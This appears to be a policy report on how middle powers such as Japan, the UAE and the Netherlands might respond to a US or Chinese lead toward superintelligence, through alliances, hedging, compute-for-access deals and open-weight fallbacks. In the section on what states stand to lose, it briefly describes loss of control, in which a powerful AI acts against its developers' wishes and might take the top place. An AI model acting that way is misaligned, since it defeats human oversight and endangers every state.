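# How Middle Powers Can Respond When One State May Gain Sole Control of Superintelligence

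## States that cannot win the race, and what they stand to lose

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a hypothetical AI that would be far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Some researchers doubt that anyone will build it soon. Companies in the United States and China make most of the world's leading AI systems. If either country gained sole control of superintelligence, every other government might permanently lose the ability to resist that country. Researchers have only recently begun to study how other governments should act before that could happen. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that scholars of international relations have written mostly about narrow AI, which is software for one domain.

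Those three distinguish superintelligence from artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI would do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans, while superintelligence would surpass people roughly as much as people surpass fieldmice. The diplomatic problem is that superintelligence might give a government a decisive strategic advantage, which is enough power to get its way against all others and to keep that position. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes how such a government could shut down every other country's AI programme by threat or by force. No rival could then arise to undo the result. Whether superintelligence would confer so much power is disputed. The "leading state" is whichever country has, or seems about to have, sole control of superintelligence.

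Writers define "middle power" differently. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* applies the term to advanced economies that have not yet settled on an AI strategy, such as Japan, India, Canada and much of Europe. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, also includes the Gulf states. Both definitions suit a discussion of technology policy, but they leave out Russia and Pakistan, whose nuclear weapons no leading state could ignore. This report therefore uses a wider definition that covers any state other than the United States or China with enough wealth, technology, arms or standing to affect the outcome.

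A small lead could turn into a large one because AI can do AI research. A company's best system writes code and helps with experiments; the next system is better at both, so the one after it comes sooner. Rendall and colleagues add that AI may also improve how chips are designed and made. Software can copy itself too, so the number of machine researchers can grow along with their skill. Such rapid progress is called an intelligence explosion. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, think "a century's worth of technological progress in a decade" is likely if nobody agrees to slow down. At that tenfold pace, a follower six months behind would lack as much progress as used to take five years. Sceptics answer that even brilliant ideas must still pass through procurement, production and daily use, all of which take time. Segal does not take superintelligence for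 granted, but concludes that the middle powers will never catch up if AI learns to improve itself quickly.

### Two countries and a remainder

Even without an intelligence explosion, the United States and China are already far ahead of other states. *Capability club*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), credited them with about 90% of the world's supercomputing capacity and with 73 cutting-edge models in 2024, compared with 13 from everyone else.

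The 90% matches a May 2025 count by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, which gave the United States about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI computing clusters and China 15%. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a newer estimate, from October 2026, based on tracing chips through customs records. It estimates that since 2022 about 72% of AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself, which leaves about 18% for the rest of the world. The change from 10% to 18% is not evidence that the rest of the world is catching up, because the older figure measures clusters and the newer one tracks chips. Local owners also don't hold all of the 18%. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025,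 up from 63% in early 2024, and these companies run data centres abroad as well as at home.

Counts of models are less reliable, because the compilers decide by hand which ones are notable. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), lists 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China, five from South Korea, and one each from Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom. South Korea's science ministry later counted 59 American, 35 Chinese and eight South Korean models for the same year, according to *Middle power AI agency* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank Brookings. For 2024, Segal has 40 American models and 15 Chinese ones, well short of ECFR's 73. The totals differ between sources, but the ranking stays the same, and South Korea is the only country that stands out behind the top two.

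The gap in investment is even starker. Stanford HAI puts American private investment in AI at $285.9 billion in 2025. Brookings compares this with $12.4 billion for China, but cautions that the Chinese figure leaves out much state-directed funding. It also expects five American companies to make more than $700 billion of capital investments in 2026, much of it for AI. In July 2026 the European Commission invited bids for up to seven "gigafactories", very large AI data centres, backed by up to €10 billion of public money. It hopes private investors will add another €20 billion. The full €30 billion would be about 5% of the capital investment expected from the five American companies in 2026 alone.

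The United States and China have very unequal amounts of compute, but the best American model was only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026). Other governments therefore cannot be sure which country they will have to deal with. Many Chinese models are also open-weight, so anyone with the hardware can download the trained parameters and run them. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Sam Winter-Levy, Alasdair Phillips-Robins and Teddy Tawil, 2026) uses the term "frontier premium" for the gap in usefulness between the best systems and open or cheap alternatives. How much a state loses without frontier access, the right and practical ability to use the most capable systems, depends on the size of this premium. If it is small, a country without access can manage with the alternatives. An intelligence explosion would probably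 make the premium enormous.

### Where a state starts, and what it holds

A state's prospects depend first on its relations with whoever leads. Those relations can change with the leader, even if the state's own industry and military stay the same. Japan would be an ally if the United States reached superintelligence first, but might be an adversary if China did.

An ally of the leading state has a claim on its protection and some hope of access to its AI. It also has the most to lose if the leader changes its policy, as Washington did in June 2026 when it temporarily withdrew foreign access to two leading American models. A non-aligned state such as Indonesia takes what it can from rival powers and mainly fears having to choose between them. A state that the leader treats as an adversary has little hope of access, and its immediate concern is that the leader will use AI against it militarily.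 Segal notes that American forces have already used Anthropic's model Claude to support operations in Iran.

The second factor is what a state has to bargain with. Winter-Levy separates countries in the frontier AI supply chain from those that only feel the technology's effects. This distinction is a useful start, but it leaves out some assets unrelated to chips.

Writers mention chip machinery more than any other asset. *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), from the London institute Chatham House, recommends four strategies. One is to specialise in one part of the supply chain, with the Netherlands as the model case. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography systems, the machines that print the finest circuits. In Taiwan, TSMC fabricates almost every leading AI chip. Each company holds a chokepoint, a stage of the supply chain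 so concentrated that its holder can stop the rest. South Korea, with its high-bandwidth memory, and Japan, with its materials and production equipment, hold similar but weaker positions. A chokepoint can expose a state to danger as well as earn it respect, and Taiwan's is within reach of the Chinese armed forces.

Other states have energy and capital. The Carnegie Endowment, another Washington think tank, describes Gulf governments offering both to AI developers while grid capacity, permits and local opposition hold back construction in the United States. Kazakhstan has cheap electricity and critical minerals. These states can help the leader build faster and at lower cost, which gives it a reason to listen to them, but it could build without any one of them.

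Russia, France, Britain, India and Pakistan have nuclear weapons. An arsenal deters attack as long as enough of it would survive a first strike to retaliate (a second-strike capability). Some analysts cited by Rendall and colleagues worry that advanced AI could find hidden submarines and mobile launchers, or build a missile defence that lets nothing through; others expect countermeasures to work. Even a secure arsenal has narrow uses. It may deter an invasion, but a state could not credibly threaten nuclear war over lesser harms, such as a cancelled software licence.

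Large markets, most obviously the European Union's, also give states some leverage. Brookings acknowledges that big American technology companies have changed their behavior in order to sell there, but it calls regulation without independent capability "dependence management". The harder the product is to do without, the more a state would hurt itself by carrying out a threat to close its market.

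Most countries have little of any of this and are buyers or recipients. Business Standard's *As US and China form AI blocs, countries increasingly torn between them* reports that researchers at AidData, a laboratory at the College of William & Mary in Virginia, found Chinese grants and loans for AI projects in at least 77 low- and middle-income countries. Many of these countries are too weak to count as middle powers, but their numbers would matter to any coalition that wanted to speak for the world.

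A state can belong to more than one of these types. France, for example, has nuclear weapons, a share in the European market and its own AI developer, Mistral. States can also lose these assets. Britain let Google buy the London laboratory DeepMind in 2014 for more than $500 million, a sale that Chatham House now counts as a major strategic loss.

### What there is to lose

Economic dependence is the mildest and most immediate of the feared losses. Gideon Rachman, in The Straits Times' *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026), judged smaller nations "already dangerously dependent" before AI adds to the problem. Brookings describes how, if a country's hospitals, power grid, armed forces and factories all run on foreign models and clouds, its parliament could still pass laws but practical control would lie elsewhere. A supplier could then harm the country just by raising prices or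 changing its product, even without superintelligence or ill will.

Coercion is the deliberate use of this dependence. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, warned of it at Davos in January 2026. ECFR describes how the United States used its technological dominance to demand concessions on trade and regulation from Britain, a close ally. Companies could also coerce states. Segal thinks AI companies might cut off a weaker state in a dispute over taxes or content moderation.

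Military defeat is much harder to recover from than a bad trade deal. A leading state with a decisive advantage could disarm an adversary, or just make clear that it could. Its allies would probably not be invaded, but they could no longer refuse its demands, and their safety would depend on the good intentions of its current and future governments.

The superpowers might also go to war before either had won the race. Rendall and colleagues describe several ways this could happen. A government that sees its rival about to pull ahead for good has a reason to strike while it still can. Nobody can count AI capability like missiles or planes, so both sides may believe they would win, and one may have suffered a cyberattack it has not yet discovered. Faster weapons leave less time to think in a crisis, and a weaker nuclear power might hand launch decisions to machines; the Soviet "dead hand" system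 is a precedent. Even an unfounded fear of a first strike could make a government quicker to attack. Middle powers would have little say, although some host bases or chip factories that both sides would want to destroy or keep.

Loss of control means powerful AI acting against its developers' wishes in a way they cannot stop. Rendall and colleagues fear that a race makes this more likely, because each side has a motive to skimp on safety. They observe that a state with a decisive advantage could turn a world of sovereign equals into a hierarchy, and that an AI beyond human control might take the top place instead. Loss of control would harm every state, whichever side it had taken. A strong patron (a superpower on which a weaker state relies for protection or AI access) offers some protection from defeat and from coercion by others, but none from a system the patron has built and cannot govern.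 A country that helps its patron go faster may be adding to the danger.

### The choices open to them

International relations has old names for the basic responses. Balancing means allying with others or arming against the strongest or most threatening state, as France and Russia did when they allied against Germany in the 1890s. Siding with a patron means committing to one superpower. (Diplomats usually call this "alignment", but in AI research that word means making a system do what its developers intend.) The United Arab Emirates sided with the United States when it became the first foreign partner in Stargate, an American project to build giant data centres, and Chatham House credits it with striking a good bargain. Hedging means keeping ties and fallbacks on several sides so that no single outcome is ruinous. In June 2026, for example, Kazakhstan's AI minister went to Washington to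 join Pax Silica, the American-led group on AI supply chains, and three weeks later he went to Shanghai to sign up as a founding member of China's World AI Cooperation Organisation.

Applied to superintelligence, these responses become five courses of action, and the first three have close relatives in Chatham House's list of strategies.

- A state can side with the leading state in return for access and protection, which pays for as long as the patron goes on sharing.
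- It can hedge, dealing with both superpowers and keeping substitutes ready, if they let it.
- Several states can pool money, chips and researchers to build a frontier system of their own, at the price of entering the race themselves.
- They can form a coalition to stop anyone from building superintelligence, which requires enough joint pressure to move two superpowers.
- Or they can accept that one state will lead and try to bind it before it gains control, by means of credible commitments: promises that others believe because breaking them would be impossible or would cost more than it gained.

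## Siding with the leading state in return for access and protection

A government that commits to one superpower can start using the best available AI quickly. Chatham House lists speed and low cost among the attractions, because the junior partner doesn't have to develop its own systems or make several suppliers' products work together. Its researchers think committing to one superpower can be the most rational choice for a country that faces an acute security threat, has few engineers or is an old friend of the superpower.

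Building a competitive frontier model would cost far more than siding with the leading state. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, told the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2026 that a group of allies would need about $500 billion over four years to do it. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) warns that states that instead limit their use of frontier AI to avoid dependence may fall further behind in science, the economy and military strength.

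The leading state also needs its allies. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026), Under Secretary William Kimmitt says that continued American leadership depends on exporting AI to allies. Allies also make chips, memory and machines that American companies cannot yet replace. The best American and Chinese models are close enough that neither government can count on winning alone, though a superpower far ahead of its rival might manage without allies.

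### What an ally can offer

In 2026, Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, proposed a plan based on this mutual need. He wrote it for liberal democracies with some influence over AI, such as Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. He thinks American companies will probably develop superintelligence, but he is unsure who would win the "industrial explosion" that might follow, in which robots build factories that build more robots. Washington would therefore want help, and he thinks allies should ask for continued access to frontier AI in return.

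The first stage of the plan is meant to keep the allies economically and militarily strong during the intelligence explosion. They would insist on the same commercial terms that American firms get, and on comparable access for their armed forces. Davidson suggests several ways to make a refusal expensive:

- Host secure data centres for AI companies in return for guaranteed access.
- Adopt AI heavily, so that a company would lose a lot of revenue by cutting the country off.
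- Buy large stakes in the companies once their shares are on the market, again in return for guarantees.
- Support American foreign policy with diplomatic and military weight, which gives Washington a reason to keep its allies strong.

He also wants allies to be able to turn to China if Washington refuses them. In case the first stage of his plan fails, a second would build limits into the leader's own AI.

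Davidson thinks the first stage might be enough. AI creates economic value only when combined with things like factories, manual workers, expert know-how and trusted brands, most of which are outside the United States. If several AI companies compete on price, most of the gains should go to the owners of the factories and brands, so most would go to other countries.

This argument fits a slow transition with several competing companies much better than it fits sole control of superintelligence. A government with sole control would face no price competition. It could also use superintelligence to design robots and factories and build them at home, so foreign factories would not stay scarce for long.

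Heavy adoption also makes the country more dependent. It gives the country some leverage as a customer over a company that worries about sales, but much less over a government that worries about its security.

### Data centres in exchange for access

Leicht describes the data-centre part of the bargain in more detail and calls it "compute-for-access". AI companies are short of capacity for inference, which means running finished models for customers, and a big data centre realistically takes 18 to 24 months to build. A country that could offer a gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, within one to two years could ask for access parity in return. The company would then sell a model in that country whenever it sold the model on the American market.

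Leicht advises governments to sign deals with AI companies rather than with Washington. Britain and the United States had a Technology Prosperity Deal that was supposed to include data centres, but in December 2025 the American side brought food safety standards into the negotiations. A government can reopen a technology deal to win something unrelated, while a company mostly wants its data centre. If Washington later considered cutting off foreign customers, Leicht expects that companies such as Nvidia and Anthropic would lobby for exemptions so that they could honour their contracts and keep the data centre capacity. The British case only partly supports him, because OpenAI also backed away from its part of the project, citing copyright and energy prices.

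His interviewer, Tom Reed, objected that the companies would be powerless if the American government ordered them to stop. Leicht answered that parity is insurance against a commercial gap, and that if Washington considers a model safe enough for every American firm, it has little security reason to keep the model from British firms. He conceded that a data centre would count for less with models that only selected organisations may use. To use those models, allied firms would have to pass security checks, including on their ties to China.

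Parity therefore protects an ally only while superintelligence is for sale. A government with sole control of it might well keep it off the market, and parity would then give the ally no access.

Leicht knows of no existing deal that contains such a guarantee. Norway negotiated its Stargate data centre before access became an urgent concern, and OpenAI has since partly withdrawn, leaving Microsoft to build it.

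Leicht, in *Import Imperatives*, suggests that a contract should also cover price rises, diverted capacity and a complete cut-off. To guard against price rises, the customer should avoid data centres and software that work with only one company's models. A supplier may also divert scarce capacity to its own training runs or to favoured customers, and countries cannot store AI as they store oil, so he recommends buying from several providers in several places. A complete cut-off is the hardest case. Secure domestic data centres could keep the most sensitive government systems running, and a second-rank developer such as France's Mistral could serve as a fallback, but he accepts that no importer can escape this risk entirely.

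### What leaders have offered

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposed in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) that a coalition of democracies should gain a clear lead in powerful AI by securing its supply chain and keeping chips from adversaries. The coalition would share the benefits with any country that supported it. As the coalition grew, its adversaries would eventually do better by accepting the same terms than by competing.

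Amodei compared the sharing to Atoms for Peace, the US programme that offered civilian nuclear technology to other countries from 1953. That history should worry both sides of such a bargain. India received a research reactor from Canada and heavy water for it from the United States, made plutonium in the reactor, and tested a nuclear device in 1974. This led supplier countries to share less. India kept its reactor, but a member of an AI coalition would mostly receive access over a network, and the supplier could withdraw that access the same day.

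Amodei has since shifted his emphasis. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he still wanted to deny China advanced chips and equip democracies with AI, but he also wanted firm limits on how democracies could use it on their own citizens. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he called for companies to coordinate on the speed of progress and for global cooperation.

The American government's offers are more modest. Pax Silica, its group on AI supply chains, began in December 2025 and grew quickly. By June 2026 its members included Argentina, India, Japan and the European Union, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). ABC Color's *La alianza de EE.UU. para suministros de IA frente a China crece* (2026) reports that the group was still based on declarations of principle at that point.

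In November ten governments agreed to protect sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure together. Their declaration, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), proposes five working groups on matters such as supply chains, AI adoption and security, but none on guaranteed access to frontier models. The declaration does not name China, but *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* (Tseng, 2026) reports that a Chinese spokeswoman objected to "exclusive groupings" the next day. A country that sides with one power may lose access to the other's technology and markets.

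Signing the declaration gave Singapore little protection from US export controls. It signed on 15 November, and the next day the Commerce Department began requiring licences for sales of advanced AI chips to Singapore, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The department considered the risk that buyers in these countries would pass chips on to other countries "higher-than-normal".

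Qatar, which had signed the same declaration, did better a week later. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) promises export approval for up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", which Tseng says has been the Trump administration's term for AI since September; the deal covers ordinary AI chips.) Up to 100,000 chips are for Qatar's national AI company and up to 200,000 are for data centres that American companies run in Qatar. Qatar had agreed in May 2025 to an economic partnership that Washington valued at at least $1.2 trillion, and it accepted strict rules on who may use the chips. Money and security conditions probably explain its success better than membership does, since Singapore is also a member.

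Washington also promotes complete packages of chips, models, security and applications through the American AI Exports Program. IT之家's *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海* reports that the Commerce Department approved the first 33 groups of companies to sell them on 16 November. These groups get priority for export licences and federal financing. Mondaq's *Commerce Calls For Proposals For American AI Exports Program* explains that proposals have a stronger case if they target markets where American involvement could decide a contest with Chinese technology. This gives Washington more reason to court a wavering government than one that has already committed. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, question whether the programme does more than approve deals that companies would have made anyway.

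### The Emirati bargain

A rich and determined state can bargain for access, as the United Arab Emirates did with the United States. The Emirates had money, energy and room for data centres, but needed American chips. G42, the country's leading AI company, began to phase out Chinese hardware in 2023 and then sold its stakes in Chinese companies, which eased American fears that technology would leak to China. In May 2025 the American government announced a deal that would let G42 buy and run a large number of advanced Nvidia chips.

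In January 2026 the United Arab Emirates became the ninth country to sign the Pax Silica declaration. Computer Weekly's *UAE signs Pax Silica declaration to advance AI-era security* lists 6G networks, data centres, mineral processing and energy as areas of cooperation "under exploration". Saeed Al Hajeri, the minister who signed, said in The National's *UAE joins US-led Pax Silica initiative in a boost to AI goals* (2026) that trusted partner status would bring faster American clearance for Emirati investments and technology that many countries cannot get.

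Analysts disagree about how good a bargain this was. Chatham House considers the UAE a valued partner and "not a vassal state", because it used its capital, energy and position to win real concessions. Leicht is less impressed, arguing that the Emiratis were in no position to ask for guaranteed access to models as well, because many people in Washington opposed sending the chips at all. Both views can be right, since the UAE has good access today but no firm promise of keeping it. In *Datacenter Delusions* (2025), Leicht had already questioned whether anyone could become an "AI oil state" and doubted that hosting computing power brings much influence. Unlike an oil state, which owns its oil, the UAE depends on an American licence for each new generation of chips.

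Hosting American data centres also turned out to be dangerous. The United States and Iran went to war in February 2026, and Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in the UAE and Bahrain. Gupta (2026), in *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War*, describes these as the first publicly confirmed military strikes on commercial AI infrastructure. Both countries host American forces, so Iran had reasons to attack them even without the data centres. But the data centres gave Iran more targets, and American protection did not stop the drones from hitting them.

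A data centre running near-superintelligent AI would be a far more valuable target than Amazon's. According to Leicht, one reason for AI companies to build abroad is to avoid having all their capacity in one country in case of geopolitical trouble. Host countries take on some of that risk, including Norway, which is far from Iran but borders Russia.

### Why weaker states join the strong

Political scientists have argued for decades about when states side with a stronger power instead of balancing against it. Stephen Walt argued in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987) that governments respond to threat more than to power alone. A state looks threatening if it has large resources, is nearby, has forces suited to attack and seems to intend aggression. Most states balance against such a neighbour, and those that give in tend to be weak and have no useful allies within reach.

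Walt's theory explains why Japan sides with the United States, which is stronger than China but farther away and seems less hostile to Japan. It also suggests that Washington weakens its own position each time it uses technology to pressure an ally. Superintelligence would make distance matter less and attack much easier, so an ally would have to judge the leader almost entirely by its intentions. If the leader had a decisive strategic advantage, no combination of states could balance against it. Every other country would then be like Walt's weak states, which side with a powerful state because they have no alternative.

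Randall Schweller thought Walt had overemphasized fear. In *Bandwagoning for Profit* (1994), he argued that states often join the stronger side for gain, as Italy did when it attacked a nearly beaten France in June 1940. His account fits the Gulf monarchies well, since they want a source of income after oil. Governments that join for gain tend to side with whichever country seems to be winning, and their chips, money and electricity then help that country win. They also have a reason to move early, while the leader is still willing to offer something in return for help.

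In *Alliances and Asymmetry* (1991), James Morrow treated alliances as trades in which a strong state usually offers security and a weaker one gives up some of its autonomy, for example by hosting bases or changing its policies. South Korea made such a trade in 1976, when it dropped its plan to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium because Washington had threatened to reconsider their ties. Morrow expected these unequal alliances to last longer than alliances between equals, because each side provides something the other cannot easily get elsewhere.

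By the same logic, siding with an AI leader might fail, because Morrow's bargain lasts only as long as the strong state wants what the weak one has. Before superintelligence, Washington wants Dutch machines, Emirati electricity and Japanese diplomatic support. Afterwards, it might be able to replace all three, and an ally that had given up its autonomy would have nothing left to trade.

### The Vassal's Wager

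*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* uses the name "Vassal's Wager" for allying with a superpower and hoping that it will respect the ally's sovereignty once it has a decisive strategic advantage. The wager succeeds only if the superpower avoids a ruinous war with its rival, keeps control of its own AI, wins the race, and then respects an ally that can no longer resist it.

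These invented numbers illustrate how quickly the overall chance of success falls as the conditions accumulate. Each chance in the middle column assumes that everything above it has gone well.

| What must happen | Illustrative chance | Chance that all has gone well so far |
|---|---|---|
| The superpowers avoid a ruinous war | 0.8 | 80% |
| The patron keeps control of its AI | 0.7 | 56% |
| The patron wins the race | 0.6 | 34% |
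| The patron respects its ally | 0.6 | 20% |

None of these figures is especially low, but multiplying them (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6) gives only about a 20% chance of success. Nobody has reliable estimates for any of the four, and 0.9 in every row would give about 66%, so a government cannot use the table to work out its real odds. The table does show that a trustworthy patron is not enough, because even if the last figure were 1, the strategy would succeed only about a third of the time.

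The chance that the leading state gains a decisive advantage is also hard to separate from the chance that a rival attacks it first. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that if democracies race to reach superintelligence first in order to protect themselves, the race defeats its own purpose. The more decisive the winner's advantage would be, the more reason the side that is falling behind has to strike first.

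Staying neutral would avoid only some of these dangers. A nuclear war between the United States and China would hurt countries that had taken no side, and so would an AI that nobody could control. In the table, war and loss of control account for a 44% chance of disaster, and a neutral state faces nearly all of it. These two dangers are good reasons to stop the race, but they give a state little reason to choose neutrality over siding with the leader.

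The choice between siding and neutrality depends on the other 56% of cases, in which one superpower wins and keeps control of its AI. In those cases, the figures above give an ally a 36% chance (0.6 × 0.6) that its patron wins and respects its sovereignty. The rival wins the other 40% of the time. If it would leave an enemy's ally alone one time in ten, that adds 4 percentage points, so the ally has a 40% chance of keeping its sovereignty. A neutral state would do equally well if either winner had a 40% chance of leaving it in peace. If winners are more likely than that to respect neutral states, neutrality is safer. If they reward friends and ignore everyone else's rights, siding is safer, and it also gives the ally better AI in the meantime.

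The case for siding with the leading state is strongest if AI progress levels off before superintelligence gives any state a decisive advantage. Siding with a patron then carries the ordinary risks of an alliance, because a disappointed ally can still look for another supplier.

Taking sides can change the first two chances as well. A country that hosts many of the patron's data centres is more likely to be attacked than one that hosts none. Help from allies may also speed up the race, which Rendall and colleagues regard as a cause of both war and loss of control. Supporters of a democratic coalition can answer that a comfortable lead would give the leader time to be careful, though this helps only if the leader uses that time. Most middle powers are too small to affect any of this much, but the Netherlands and Taiwan control chokepoints, so their choice of side affects how dangerous the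 race is for everyone. They would also have more influence than most if they tried to stop the race.

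## Hedging between the powers

A government that commits to one superpower does well only if that superpower wins, keeps control of its AI and continues to share it. A government that hedges gives up some benefit in good outcomes to avoid ruin in bad ones.

Whether a country should hedge depends partly on how likely its patron is to keep sharing. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose commitment is worth 10 to the country if the patron shares and 0 if it stops, while hedging is worth 7 and 4. If p is the chance that the patron shares, commitment is worth 10p on average and hedging is worth 7p + 4(1 − p). Hedging is therefore better on average when p is below 4/7, or about 57%. A government that especially fears the worst case should hedge even when p is somewhat higher.

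Most disputes about hedging concern the 7 and the 4. The 7 holds only if the patron tolerates a partner with other options. The 4 holds only if the fallback is still useful when the country needs it, which depends largely on how AI develops.

### Four ways AI could develop

Winter-Levy and his colleagues at Carnegie sort the possibilities into four scenarios, based on how fast the best systems improve and how large the frontier premium is. A small premium favours countries that use AI well, because everyone can get good systems, while a large one favours the suppliers and whoever they choose to serve.

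| Scenario | Progress | Frontier premium | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt for Advantage | Slow | Small | Countries that put widely available AI to work |
| Transform or Die | Fast | Small | Countries that can reorganise their firms and public services quickly |
| Tiered Access | Slow | Large | Suppliers and the customers they admit to the top tier |
| Chokepoint World | Fast | Large | The leading state and the few countries it cannot do without |

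In Chokepoint World, huge amounts of computing power bring large gains, and one or a few companies build systems that others cannot easily copy. These companies keep their methods secret and prevent distillation (training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers). Export controls help preserve the American lead in chips, so the gap with China grows. As the models become more useful for cyberattack and war, security agencies press for tighter limits on who may use them. Sole control of superintelligence would be the extreme case of this scenario.

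The two variables are connected because progress that depends on vast computing power also tends to widen the leader's advantage. The world may also move from one scenario to another, so a policy that suits today's premium could fail within a few years. For example, rapid adoption works well when good models are cheap and plentiful, but in Chokepoint World it can leave a country dependent on a supplier that is no longer willing to sell.

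Winter-Levy and his co-authors therefore look for policies that work in several scenarios. They rate control of a chokepoint highest because it is useful in almost every scenario and most useful in the dangerous ones, at least while the leader still needs what the chokepoint supplies. Where the right policy is unclear, they advise governments to keep their options open, gather information and insure against the worst scenarios.

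They also warn against waiting for certainty, citing Taiwan's investment in semiconductors in the early 1980s and China's in electric vehicles in the 2010s. But these examples were chosen because the investments succeeded, and a government deciding today cannot know which of its bets will look as good in 40 years.

### How much independence is enough

Chatham House offers governments four approaches: specialise in one part of the supply chain, commit to a superpower, share resources with other countries, or hedge. A country can combine them. The Netherlands specialises in chip machinery and is an American ally, while Japan relies on Washington for its security and hedges on some technology.

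Chatham House describes a hedger as a country that assembles its AI from several foreign suppliers and builds its own only where independence matters most. Japan uses Nvidia chips and American clouds, works with domestic firms such as SoftBank, and pays for Japanese-language models for government services. The approach suits rich countries with many engineers and no immediate threat to their existence. Chatham House names Japan and Singapore as examples. These conditions exclude some of the states with the most at stake, such as Taiwan.

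Brookings proposes a similarly modest goal it calls "modular sovereignty", in which a country keeps control of the most important layers of its AI and accepts foreign suppliers for the rest. In its view, middle powers should neither try to match the superpowers nor cut themselves off. They would need enough capacity, choice and bargaining power to keep dependence from becoming subordination, and the ability to move their data and software between suppliers.

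Brookings would concentrate the effort on AI for machines and infrastructure, where American companies are less entrenched than in chatbots and office software. China is already strong there, accounting for 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, so competing on price would fail. But operators of hospitals, power grids and railways may refuse Chinese controllers at any price, which would give Japanese, Korean and European suppliers a market. Governments could enlarge that market by promising to buy from these suppliers. Public authorities in the European Union spend about €2 trillion a year on goods and services, and Brookings wants them to reserve a share of their spending in certain categories for suppliers from the participating countries.

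The plan would still cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, and Brookings acknowledges that the most plausible European and national funds could supply only tens of billions. The plan would protect a country well against an overbearing supplier, but much less against a state with superintelligence, which could probably design better robots and break into the systems that run the grid.

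### Several suppliers

The simplest hedge is to buy from more than one company. A government can then drop a supplier that raises its prices, goes bankrupt or suffers a long breakdown, provided it can switch to another. Chatham House warns that a customer can become locked in without noticing, as its data formats, software and staff training come to fit one product. It recommends that governments adopt procurement rules requiring products to work together, hold money in reserve, and negotiate agreements with substitute suppliers in advance. All of this takes skilled staff and costs more than buying from one company. For armed forces, Gupta adds, using several suppliers also makes it less clear who is accountable.

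A second supplier helps only if the two are unlikely to fail together. If each had a one-in-ten chance of failing in a given year, and the failures were unrelated, both would fail in the same year once a century on average. But if one government can stop both, the second supplier adds no protection against that government.

In June 2026, Washington ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign users, less than two weeks after the company had extended access to Mythos, its most advanced model at the time, to governments and institutions in 15 partner countries. Anthropic could not check users' nationalities in real time, so it suspended Mythos and a related model for everyone until the government lifted the controls. OpenAI also limited access to its newest model, apparently under government pressure. A foreign ministry with contracts at both companies would have had neither company's latest model.

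Some governments had already begun to expect less access to frontier models. ORF Middle East, a think tank, reports that in May a Singaporean minister told parliament not to "assume that we will always have early access to every frontier model".

### Open-weight models as a fallback

No government can recall a model that other countries have already downloaded, so an open-weight model protects a country against the kind of order Washington gave in June. The country has to pay for hardware and engineers and keep the model safe itself. It also still depends on a foreign developer for the next version, which is why Chatham House regards reliance on open models as a possible form of dependence. Leicht, writing for AI Frontiers in 2025, thought harmful misuse might force even China to stop releasing models close to the frontier.

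Open models are now fairly close to the best closed ones. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that they had trailed by an average of four months since January, up from around three months in its October 2025 estimate. The four-month figure comes from an index that combines many tests. Kimi K2.6, an open model released by the Chinese company Moonshot in April 2026, scored 151.6 on this index. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5.

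The lag is longer for some skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists estimates of six to seven months for cyber capabilities (October 2026) and about seven months for a test of visual reasoning (September). The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) put the cyber lag at four to seven months, down from an earlier range of six to ten months.

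Published tests may also make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compares public tests with private ones and concludes that the public tests understate open models' lag by almost a factor of two. The private tests may underrate Chinese models, though, because testers often run them through other companies' servers, where bugs can lower the scores.

How much worse a government's fallback is depends on the speed of progress as well as the lag in months. Suppose capability is measured by something that can double, such as the length of a task that a system can finish by itself. If this measure doubles every D months, a model that is L months behind is L/D doublings behind, and the frontier system's capability is 2^(L/D) times as great.

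| Time capability takes to double | Frontier advantage with a 4-month lag | Frontier advantage with a 7-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2 times (1 doubling) | 3.4 times (1.75 doublings) |
| 2 months | 4 times (2 doublings) | 11 times (3.5 doublings) |
| 1 month | 16 times (4 doublings) | 128 times (7 doublings) |

Suppose a country's fallback is open models that lag the frontier by four months. If the length of task that AI can handle doubles every four months, the fallback could handle eight-hour tasks when the frontier system could handle 16-hour ones. If it doubled every month, the same lag would limit the fallback to one-hour tasks, and the country would lose most of the value of its insurance.

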